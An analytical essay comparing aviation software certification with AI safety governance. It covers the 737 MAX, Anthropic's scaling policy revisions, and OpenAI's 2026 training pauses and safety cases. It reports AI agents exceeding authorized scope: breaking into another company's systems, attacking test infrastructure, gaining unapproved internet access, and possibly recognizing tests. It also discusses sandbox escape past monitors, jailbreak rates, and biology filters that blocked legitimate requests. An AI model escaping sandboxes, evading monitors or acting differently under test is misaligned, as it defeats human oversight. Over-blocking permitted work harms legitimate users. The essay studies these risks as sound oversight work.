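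The alternative of fixing bugs until the software hardly ever fails has diminishing returns. The bugs that cause frequent failures turn up first, so each later fix takes more work and improves reliability less. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and testers would have to run the software for a long time to rule that out.

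Separate teams could also write different versions of the program, with the output decided by majority vote. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. Two versions will be wrong at the same moment about once in 100 million hours if the failures are independent, but it could happen as often as once in 100 hours if they aren't. In the best-known experiment, researchers collected 27 versions of one program and gave them a million test inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

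### What good practice proves

The committee behind DO-178C left out guidance on predicting software reliability because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. A manufacturer can show that it worked carefully by meeting all 71 objectives, but this doesn't establish how often its software will fail.

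A failure rate is hard to infer from good development practice. The FAA allows a major failure 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, but Level A has only nine more objectives than Level C and 25 more independent checks. Nobody has shown that this extra work makes software 10,000 times more reliable. A developer's past success doesn't help much either. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all n previous uses, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next program still has a 1-in-12 chance of falling short.

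Other industries have the same difficulty. IEC 61508, a general standard for automatic safety systems in places such as factories and chemical plants, defines four safety integrity levels. The table gives the limits for systems that run continuously and Ladkin's figures for the testing each level would need.

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour must be below | Failure-free hours needed for 95 percent confidence |
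|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 3 million (340 years) |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million (34,000 years) |

These rates apply to a complete safety function, including its hardware, but not to software alone, because the standard treats software failures as design mistakes rather than random events. For software, the standard recommends stricter practices at each higher level. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of the standard still couldn't agree on what following those practices showed about a system's reliability.

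Critics faulted aviation for requiring a very low failure rate and then accepting weaker evidence because nobody could prove that software achieved that rate. Defenders of the standard used the same mathematics to argue that regulators were right not to ask for a demonstration, since none was possible.

Aviation's safety record supports the defenders to some extent. Butler and Finelli expected major disasters to become more frequent unless engineers changed how they designed and checked life-critical systems. But *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. This record is impressive, but it depends on what counts as a software failure, and it doesn't show which of the standard's objectives matter.

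### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a function much like the one in the example. Its new engines tended to push the nose up at steep angles of attack, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) traces MCAS through certification. Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major because it assumed the pilots would notice and correct it immediately. The ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic ones, so this classification allowed Boeing to let a single sensor trigger MCAS.

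Boeing checked its assumption with pilots in a simulator. The tests moved the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, as MCAS would. But they left out the false sensor reading that might trigger MCAS. In a real airplane, the same false reading also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall and sets off alerts about airspeed and altitude. The test pilots therefore didn't have to deal with all these problems at once, as an airline crew would.

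In October 2018, on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, one angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other. The flight-control software MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered all but the last few, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea. On the airplane's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, switched off the motor that moves the stabilizer and landed safely. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after another false reading. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

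MCAS responded to the false readings as its designers had intended it to respond to true ones. The testing Level A requires would not have caught this, because it checks code against requirements, and the requirements were wrong. Boeing could have corrected the classification in 2016, when it expanded MCAS to work at lower speeds and had pilots reassess the hazards in a simulator, but it kept the rating of "major."

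The FAA might have caught the mistake if it had done more of the checking. World of Aviation reports that the agency delegated parts of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had only 47 employees, and the agency didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The independent checks in DO-178C wouldn't have solved this, because they require the checker to be someone other than the author, but both can work for the same company, under the same pressure to finish. The House committee's staff blamed production pressure, faulty assumptions and weak oversight.

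Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules, and the committee's staff took this as evidence that the rules themselves were flawed. The staff have a point, because Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with FAA guidance, and the NTSB (2019) faulted that guidance for not adequately considering how simultaneous alerts could affect pilots.

After the crashes, FAA (2022) listed the reliance on a single sensor first among the safety issues with MCAS. FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that an advisory board reviewed Boeing's hazard assessments and fault trees for the redesigned version. The Senate Commerce Committee found that even then, Boeing improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

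### Grading an AI model

Regulators could grade AI by its worst consequences even though they can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The FAA already does something similar for evacuation equipment, which it exempts from its probability rules because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the probability of a dangerous failure. It requires specific design features or reliability tests instead.

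But the aviation scale stops much too low for AI. Its top class starts at two deaths and also includes a crash that kills 500 people. An AI scale would need higher classes for harms such as an engineered pandemic or human extinction. If people think every frontier model could conceivably contribute to extinction, every model would get the top grade, and the grades would no longer help a company decide where to be most careful.

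Aircraft makers avoid this by grading each system separately. A passenger entertainment system can stay at Level E as long as it can't interfere with the flight controls. An AI company could similarly give a model that only answers customers' questions a lower grade than the same model running experiments on the company's servers. This would work for harms that depend on what the model can reach, but not for biological weapons, because a criminal could get help with those from an ordinary chatbot. Anyone who stole the model could also remove the limits the company had put on its use.

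The grade would also depend on assumptions about how the humans in charge would respond to a problem. OpenAI's monitoring system, for instance, relies on employees to judge its most serious alerts quickly. If a company gave a model a lower grade because its staff could always step in, it would be making the same kind of assumption Boeing made about pilots. It could test that assumption with surprise drills in which several alerts arrive at once and some are false.

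### Who checks, and what has changed

Independent checking should transfer well to AI, and it is probably the cheapest part of the aviation system to adopt. A company could start by having people who didn't train a model test it for dangerous behavior. The 737 MAX case suggests that some of the testers should also work outside the company.

AI companies increasingly use models to check other models, which raises the problem Butler and Finelli described. Separate teams of programmers made overlapping mistakes even though they shared only the task. Two models trained on mostly the same data have more in common than those teams did, and two copies of one model are identical. A second copy is therefore not an independent check, just as a backup computer running the same program does not protect against a bug in that program.

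Change control is harder to transfer to AI. A company can easily record every version of a model, its instructions and the tools it can use, and require a safety review whenever one of them changes. But the review is harder than it is for an ordinary program, where engineers can often show that a change to one part doesn't affect the rest. Further training can adjust numbers throughout a model, and nobody can tell from looking at them which behaviors have changed. A careful company would have to repeat most of its safety tests after each round of training, which would be expensive, though computers could do much of the work.

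### Behavior that nobody specified

Tracing requirements to code doesn't transfer to language models, because nobody writes the part of a model that answers a question about chemistry. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the answers improve, and engineers can't identify which ones implement a particular requirement. DO-178C also requires confidence that software does nothing beyond its intended function, whereas people value frontier models partly because they can do things nobody planned. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on neural networks in aviation, describes a mismatch between machine learning, in which developers repeatedly adjust models using data, and standards based on approving documents stage by stage.

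*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework* fits Scrum, a popular method of developing software in short cycles, to DO-178C, so repeated adjustment alone is probably not the obstacle. The lack of a specification is much harder to fix. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a review that found no single method of certifying machine learning is sufficient at every level of criticality. Mathematical proof, monitoring during use and limits built into the surrounding system each meet only some of the objectives.

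Much of the code around a model is ordinary software, including the programs that control who can copy the model, which computers it can reach and how staff shut it down. Engineers can write requirements for these programs and trace each requirement to code in the usual way. If a company believes losing control of a model would be catastrophic, it has no good technical excuse for building the shutdown system to a lower standard than an autopilot.

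A company could run three billion short tests of a chatbot much faster than an airline could fly three billion hours. At a cent each, the tests would cost $30 million, which a frontier developer could afford. Cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible for other software too, as Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011. The main questions then are whether the tests are realistic and whether the program that marks them can recognize a failure.

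Those doubts are serious for AI. Ladkin explains that the 3/p rule requires test inputs to have the same distribution as inputs in later use, and testers to notice every failure. He describes software with a hidden maintenance mode that starts when it receives one particular combination of inputs. A customer could study years of perfect operation, then install the software somewhere that combination occasionally comes up, and it would fail. In another case, developers were sure that their software didn't depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working properly when assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

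People can ask a chatbot anything, and criminals will search for the rare inputs that make it misbehave. A model might also act differently when it recognizes a test, and then even a huge number of clean results would reveal little about how it behaves in use. The tests are still useful for estimating how often accidental errors occur in routine work. Three million representative conversations without a failure would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate was below 1 in a million. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would still allow up to 100 failures a day. That many might be acceptable if the failures were bad cooking advice, but not if they were instructions that help someone make a weapon.

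### Proposals for AI levels

Europe's aviation regulator has started to adapt its methods to AI. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) summarizes the agency's 2024 guidance, which classifies AI by what it does and how much authority the human keeps. Level 1 covers AI that assists a person, and Level 2 covers AI that works with a person as a team. The agency also describes "learning assurance", which adds checks on the training data and the trained model to the usual engineering steps. These levels suit a system with a defined job on an airplane better than a general-purpose model.

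*Bounding the Black Box* proposes certifying AI statistically and cites DO-178 as evidence that regulators can set verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds for very complex systems. This misreads the standard. The FAA sets a quantitative threshold for the airplane's systems, but for software it accepts evidence of careful work because nobody can verify that the software meets the threshold. Statistical certification could still work for AI where failures are easy to recognize and the company knows what people will ask, but it would depart from the aviation model.

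*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has the proposal that best fits frontier companies. Its four AI Assurance Levels grade how thoroughly outsiders examine a company. At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system through the kind of access customers have, with a little confidential information. At the second, they spend months or longer, interview staff, see records of how the company allocates its compute, and can test a model with its safeguards removed. At the third, the lead auditor stays for several years, has full access to the models' inner workings, and can investigate any area of concern.

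This would address the weakness in oversight that the 737 MAX exposed, because auditors could question the company's assumptions as well as its paperwork. But the levels describe how confident an auditor can be, whereas a DO-178C level depends on how bad a failure would be. A regulator would still need a rule for deciding which level each model requires.

Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. The FAA certified the first 737, the MAX's predecessor, in 1967, and a manufacturer can spread the cost of certifying a design over decades of sales. A frontier model may be obsolete within a year, so an audit that takes several months could use up much of its commercial life. Continuous oversight at the third level would reduce the delay, because auditors who already knew the company could concentrate on what had changed since the last model.

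## Safeguards tied to capability: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023, Anthropic wrote rules for itself, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that tie its safeguards to what a model can do. A model that can help someone build a weapon gets much stronger safeguards than the ordinary ones. Like the levels aviation regulators assign to software based on how bad a failure would be, these rules don't require an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. But the policy is voluntary, and Anthropic has revised it eight times. In February 2026, it replaced its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind with promises that depend on what its rivals do.

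### If-then commitments

Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on biosafety levels, the grades of precaution that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Biosafety levels grew out of the containment levels that biologists proposed at Asilomar in 1975. Anthropic (2026) describes the basic idea as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards to stop customers from misusing the model and to stop thieves from copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

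Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined until it knew more about what stronger models could do. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it also promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. If those measures weren't ready, the company would have to stop, whatever its competitors were doing.

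Anthropic hoped that its staff would finish safeguards sooner if a launch depended on them. It also hoped that other companies would copy the policy, and that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act.

In October 2024 the company described what it planned for ASL-3. Anthropic (2026) lists four layers of protection against misuse:

- Anthropic would vet partners who needed looser safeguards for legitimate work.
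- Classifiers, which are AI models trained to spot dangerous content, would check each question and each answer as the model wrote it.
- A cheap model would scan conversations afterward and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model.
- Staff would respond quickly to new jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards.

To prevent theft, Anthropic planned to require several people to approve access to its model weights, plant fake weights as bait, and search its offices for listening devices.

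Anthropic first used ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to a summary of the model's *System card*, Anthropic couldn't rule out from its tests that the model gave enough help with weapons to need these safeguards. Anthropic later judged that the cost to the company had been reasonable.

### What Anthropic changed

Several early revisions fixed rules that had worked badly. During the policy's first year, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late and concluded that a three-month schedule made its teams rush. It had also promised a safety margin large enough that a model would stay below a threshold even after a sixfold increase in effective compute (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips). But its researchers couldn't predict capabilities well enough to know whether they had that margin.

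The table gives the main changes, drawn mostly from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | What became looser | What became stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full testing every six months, not three; no sixfold margin; a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own no longer triggers safeguards automatically | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; Anthropic must argue that a model is well short of each threshold |
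| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programs |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No unconditional promise to pause; no fixed list of safeguards for future models | Regular published risk reports; outside review in some cases |
| 3.2, April 2026 | | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers |
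| 3.4, July 2026 | Only some employees, at least 200, must see the full risk reports | Anthropic must disclose each time it removes something from a public report |

Version 2.2 lowered the security standard in the same month that Anthropic first had to meet it. The company's explanation is plausible. It thought the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft by one of a few employees. But people are likely to doubt a company's reasons when it changes a requirement just as it falls due.

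Version 3.0 was a much bigger change. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic is about to build one and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. But Anthropic makes no promise to delay if a careless rival is close behind, which is when it would be under the most pressure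 to weaken its precautions. It adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

### Why the promise became conditional

Anthropic argues that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society. If a careful company stopped development while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do useful safety research on the most advanced models.

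The company also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. By February 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Evidence this weak didn't persuade other companies or governments to act, and the federal government had become more interested in competitiveness than safety.

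Some of the safeguards for later levels may also be impossible for any one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research organization, judged that stopping top-priority theft attempts by the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

This last argument is good on security but weaker on pausing, because a company can't build defenses against a determined superpower by itself but can stop training a model by itself. The case against stopping alone depends on Anthropic being safer than whoever would take its place, and Charles Jones observed that each of its rivals can tell itself the same thing.

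*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argues that the promise was never as firm as people thought. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and it had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily think the company had committed itself irrevocably. If he is right about the wording, Anthropic broke no promise, but the earlier versions also gave the public less protection than many readers assumed.

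### Two thresholds for biology

Anthropic has applied the policy most fully to chemical and biological weapons. The policy sets one threshold, CB-1, for known weapons and a higher one, CB-2, for new weapons.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What Anthropic plans | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
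| CB-2 | Replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could develop a new weapon about as harmful as Covid-19 or worse | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses of the model; advise governments on the most worrying routes to a weapon | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security near the second-highest of RAND's five levels |

For the lower threshold, Anthropic expects to always meet its own recommendation for the industry. For the higher threshold, it recommends security against well-funded attackers but promises only to make wider use of protections at least as strong as its existing ones.

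Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1. For its strongest models, Anthropic handles this danger by releasing the same model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos.

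These safeguards also block some harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of times Fable 5 blocked biology requests by about 85 percent, because it was stopping too many legitimate ones. It still blocked work in areas such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. The change may not have reduced protection if the filter has become better at distinguishing dangerous requests from ordinary ones, but an outsider would need to see a sample of the requests to know.

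Anthropic also rewrote CB-2 in May 2026. Under the April wording, given in *CB Threat Models*, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help a team with expert backing make a weapon far more damaging than Covid-19. The new wording makes the threshold easier to cross by lowering the required damage to about that of Covid-19. It also makes the threshold harder to cross, because significant help now counts only if the model can stand in for a rare specialist.

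The second change mattered by June, when Mythos 5 came out. Anthropic found it much less clear than with earlier models whether Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, and thought that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced groups. That would have met one of the two conditions in the April wording. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

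### The evidence on Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed CB-2 either. Its evidence included an exercise in which people worked with the model on two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report, in which graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. In one scenario 13 of the 16 participants thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, and in the other 14 of 16 did.

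If participants used all 16 hours, the model made them about seven times faster. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analyzing data, but it cited papers that were only loosely relevant, overestimated how new its ideas were, and misjudged which technical details mattered. Anthropic's threshold concerns whether a model can replace a specialist's judgment, so a large gain in speed isn't enough to cross it.

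Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short, but he objects that Anthropic collects numbers without explaining what number would have changed its decision. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, suddenly making them more capable, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

This is a serious worry because the model's abilities are uneven. Suppose developing a weapon takes five skills and a model has mastered four. Each new version may improve those four slightly without making the project feasible. Then an improvement in judgment, or a better method of checking the model's ideas, supplies the missing skill, and the other four become dangerous at once. A feasibility score of 3 wouldn't show how close the model was to that point. The sixfold margin that Anthropic dropped in 2024 was meant to give warning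 before a model reached a threshold, but it was based on computing power, so it wouldn't help if the jump came from using an existing model in a new way.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, whose reviewers had no part in Anthropic's tests, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably fell short of CB-2. But the reviewers point out that the decision depended heavily on the judgment of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that only three had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. They estimate that the human participants in one automated test of designing RNA sequences had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated the model's abilities. They also find no sign that anyone outside Anthropic had checked the biology judgment, although outsiders had examined the model for other risks.

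### When AI speeds up AI research

Mowshowitz does dispute Anthropic's decision on another threshold, for AI that automates AI research. Shortly before Mythos 5.2 came out, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3.

This threshold is one of the few defined with numbers. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also count the threshold as crossed if the pace of overall AI progress doubled, plausibly because of automation, and progress seemed likely to accelerate further.

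A factor of 1.9 is close to a doubling, but the two figures may measure different things. If AI progress would have fallen by half this year without AI tools, and the tools kept it at last year's pace, then they doubled progress compared with a world without them, even though progress was no faster than last year. In July Anthropic revised the policy to make clear that this wouldn't cross the threshold, since such a trend might continue at the same speed. The distinction is reasonable, but it also makes it easier for the company to conclude that it is still below the threshold.

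Anthropic's conditional promises to delay apply only once a model crosses the research threshold. It must get an outside review only if a model has crossed that threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public report, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. So if Anthropic judges that a model is below the threshold, usually no outsider has to check its reasoning.

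### Google DeepMind and the 2026 index

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, based on the same principle, in 2024. It calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and requires stronger security or limits on use when a model reaches one. In its July 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute credited the company with extending the framework to manipulation, misalignment and models used only internally, but found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. Anthropic does name an officer responsible for its policy, although that officer and the chief executive normally make the final decision together.

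The institute's researchers collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, covering 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

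The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. Reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it hoped to start a race to the top, and in February it could fairly claim that others had copied its framework. By July the companies were also moving in the same direction on pausing, but the index doesn't show that the others were following Anthropic, since they all faced the same competitive pressure.

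Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+, the same as the previous winter, after it dropped the pause promise. Its B- for safety frameworks was the highest grade in that area, ahead of OpenAI's C+ and Google DeepMind's C. Each grade covers many practices, so the grades are a poor guide to how much any one commitment was worth.

The letter grades also depend on who assigns them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several panelists share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies that release their weights for others to adapt and inspect. These are fair cautions about the grades, but the finding on pause pledges depends much less on the panel's views, because anyone can compare Anthropic's old promise with the new one.

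### Who writes the thresholds

Anthropic describes its approach as "proportional, iterative, and exportable". The claim to be proportional has merit because the policy requires more care when a model is more dangerous, unlike a rule that sets aside a fixed share of computing power or money. For example, Anthropic added its ASL-3 safeguards when it could no longer rule out that a model needed them. The policy also specifies what engineers should build, which a spending target doesn't.

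One objection to the policy is that Anthropic sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests, decides whether a model has passed, and can change the rules if it doesn't like the result. An aircraft manufacturer can influence its regulator, as happened with the 737 MAX, but it can't rewrite the certification standard the month before a launch.

Anthropic's best reply is that it wrote the rules in 2023, when its models were essentially chatbots and nobody knew which tests would be informative or which safeguards would work. Keeping a bad rule for the sake of consistency would not make a company safer.

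That justifies some of the revisions better than others. Anthropic stopped treating self-replication as an automatic trigger because it came to believe that the abilities it had in mind weren't dangerous enough to need ASL-3. The biologists of 1975 planned to relax their precautions in the same way. But Anthropic made its pause promise conditional because it had decided that pausing on its own wouldn't help, not because it had learned that powerful models were less dangerous than it had feared. The care it promises for its most capable models now depends partly on how careful its rivals are, so two equally dangerous models could get different treatment because of what another company was doing.

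Under the new version, if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that other companies create anyway, its board and the trust must both approve the risk report. The company must also explain how the comparison affected its decision, and acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to replace its verbal thresholds with numbers tied to risk. Nobody can yet calculate such a number for new biological weapons, for the same reasons that a regulator couldn't enforce a nuclear-style limit on extinction risk. But a company can attach numbers to test results without knowing the probability of an attack. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes a series of warning levels below the main threshold, with triggers fixed before testing. At present, any missing ability is a reason to conclude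 that a model hasn't crossed CB-2. With warning levels, partial evidence would be a reason to add safeguards, and the company would have to justify not adding them.

Anthropic could, for example, announce that a feasibility score of 5 out of 10 would trigger stricter access rules for the next Mythos model. The choice of 5 would be partly arbitrary, and a handful of graders could disagree about whether a report deserved a 4 or a 5. But announcing a threshold would still answer Mowshowitz's question about what result would have changed the decision, and everyone could see if the company later raised it to 7.

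## Proof before proceeding: OpenAI's 2026 pauses and safety cases

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause. By the end of September, OpenAI had twice stopped training its most advanced models and was starting to require a written safety argument before a large training run could continue. These steps reflect the strictest standard of care, under which a developer must stop work until it can show that its next step is safe.

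Under this standard, unlike most others, a developer can't go ahead when nobody knows how dangerous a model is.

### The parts of a safety case

Developers in older industries usually make this kind of demonstration in a safety case, which contains a claim about the system, an argument for the claim, evidence for each step of the argument, and the conditions under which the claim holds.

Suppose a company wants to train a model for 30 days on tasks in which it writes and runs code, and the engineers worry that it will copy itself to a computer outside the company. The table outlines a case they might write. (All the details are invented.)

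| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the model tries to copy itself out during this run, it has less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of succeeding |
| Argument | It would have to break out of its sandbox, the sealed environment it works in, and also get past the monitor |
| Evidence | Hired attackers failed to break out in two months; the monitor caught all 300 escape attempts that engineers planted |
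| Conditions | This version of the model, no internet connection, monitoring always on, staff on call |

A reviewer should send this case back because it doesn't support the figure of 1 in 10,000. Catching all 300 planted attempts shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100 attempts of that kind. To reach 1 in 10,000, the sandbox would also have to hold 99 times in 100, and the two protections would have to fail independently. Two months of failed attacks don't establish that the sandbox is that reliable, and a model that is good at breaking out of sandboxes is probably also good at avoiding monitors.

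The conditions in the safety case limit what the company may do later. If someone gives the model internet access on the twelfth day, the case no longer covers the run, and the company has to stop until the engineers have revised the case.

Buhl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that frontier developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. By "safe enough" they mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so a safety case is not a mathematical proof, and somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. They count training and fine-tuning as development, which matters because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it.

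The easiest safety case to make is that a model isn't capable of causing the harm in question. When AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, began sketching safety cases for future models, existing ones still lacked the abilities needed for an irreversible loss of human control, and tests of those abilities were enough evidence. Once a model does well on those tests, its developer has to show instead that its safeguards would hold or that the model wouldn't try to cause the harm.

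### The summer pause

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI became unable to make that argument for cyberattacks. In July, its agents broke into systems belonging to another AI company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then determined job by job which could safely resume.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack skills. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development and pause internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's existing *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a Critical threshold, whether or not the company plans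 to release it. OpenAI applied stricter controls before it had established that Astra was that dangerous, as this yardstick requires.

On August 18 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. During the pause, it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring, which now costs about a fifth as much as the inference it covers. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and researchers used smaller runs in the meantime to test the safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment jobs into the new environments ahead of other work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described this as a shift of resources toward safety.

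The large run restarted on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The post contains the kind of evidence a safety case would need, though it isn't a safety case itself.

OpenAI built a test from the July incident to find out whether Astra would misbehave. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56 percent of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. But OpenAI didn't say how many tests it ran, which makes Astra's result hard to interpret. After 100 tests without an attempt, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. Astra may also have recognized the scenario, since the incident had been in the news for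 weeks and OpenAI had trained the model specifically to stay within its authorized scope.

OpenAI found a gap in its safeguards against criminals when it tested jailbreaks for cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. About 1 request in 12 still got past Astra, so the argument for release depended on the filters and account checks around the model. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, a restriction that a safety case would call a condition of use.

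### Eleven days in September

On September 20, a research model gained limited internet access that it wasn't supposed to have. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, but kept ChatGPT and other public services running. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received the alert three minutes later. The company decided not to restart the affected run and planned a new one with more alignment training.

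OpenAI stopped the run less than three weeks after declaring its safeguards sufficient, although it rated this incident as less serious than the earlier ones and could have fixed the hole and carried on. Stopping makes more sense if we think of the run as resting on a safety case that relied on both the sandbox and the monitor. The monitor had worked, but the safety case lost half its support when the sandbox failed, and nobody yet knew whether the sandbox had other holes.

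Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes OpenAI as saying it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company also expected to have to "hit pause" again. Its condition for resuming doesn't specify a test or a level of confidence, and it leaves OpenAI to judge whether the condition has been met.

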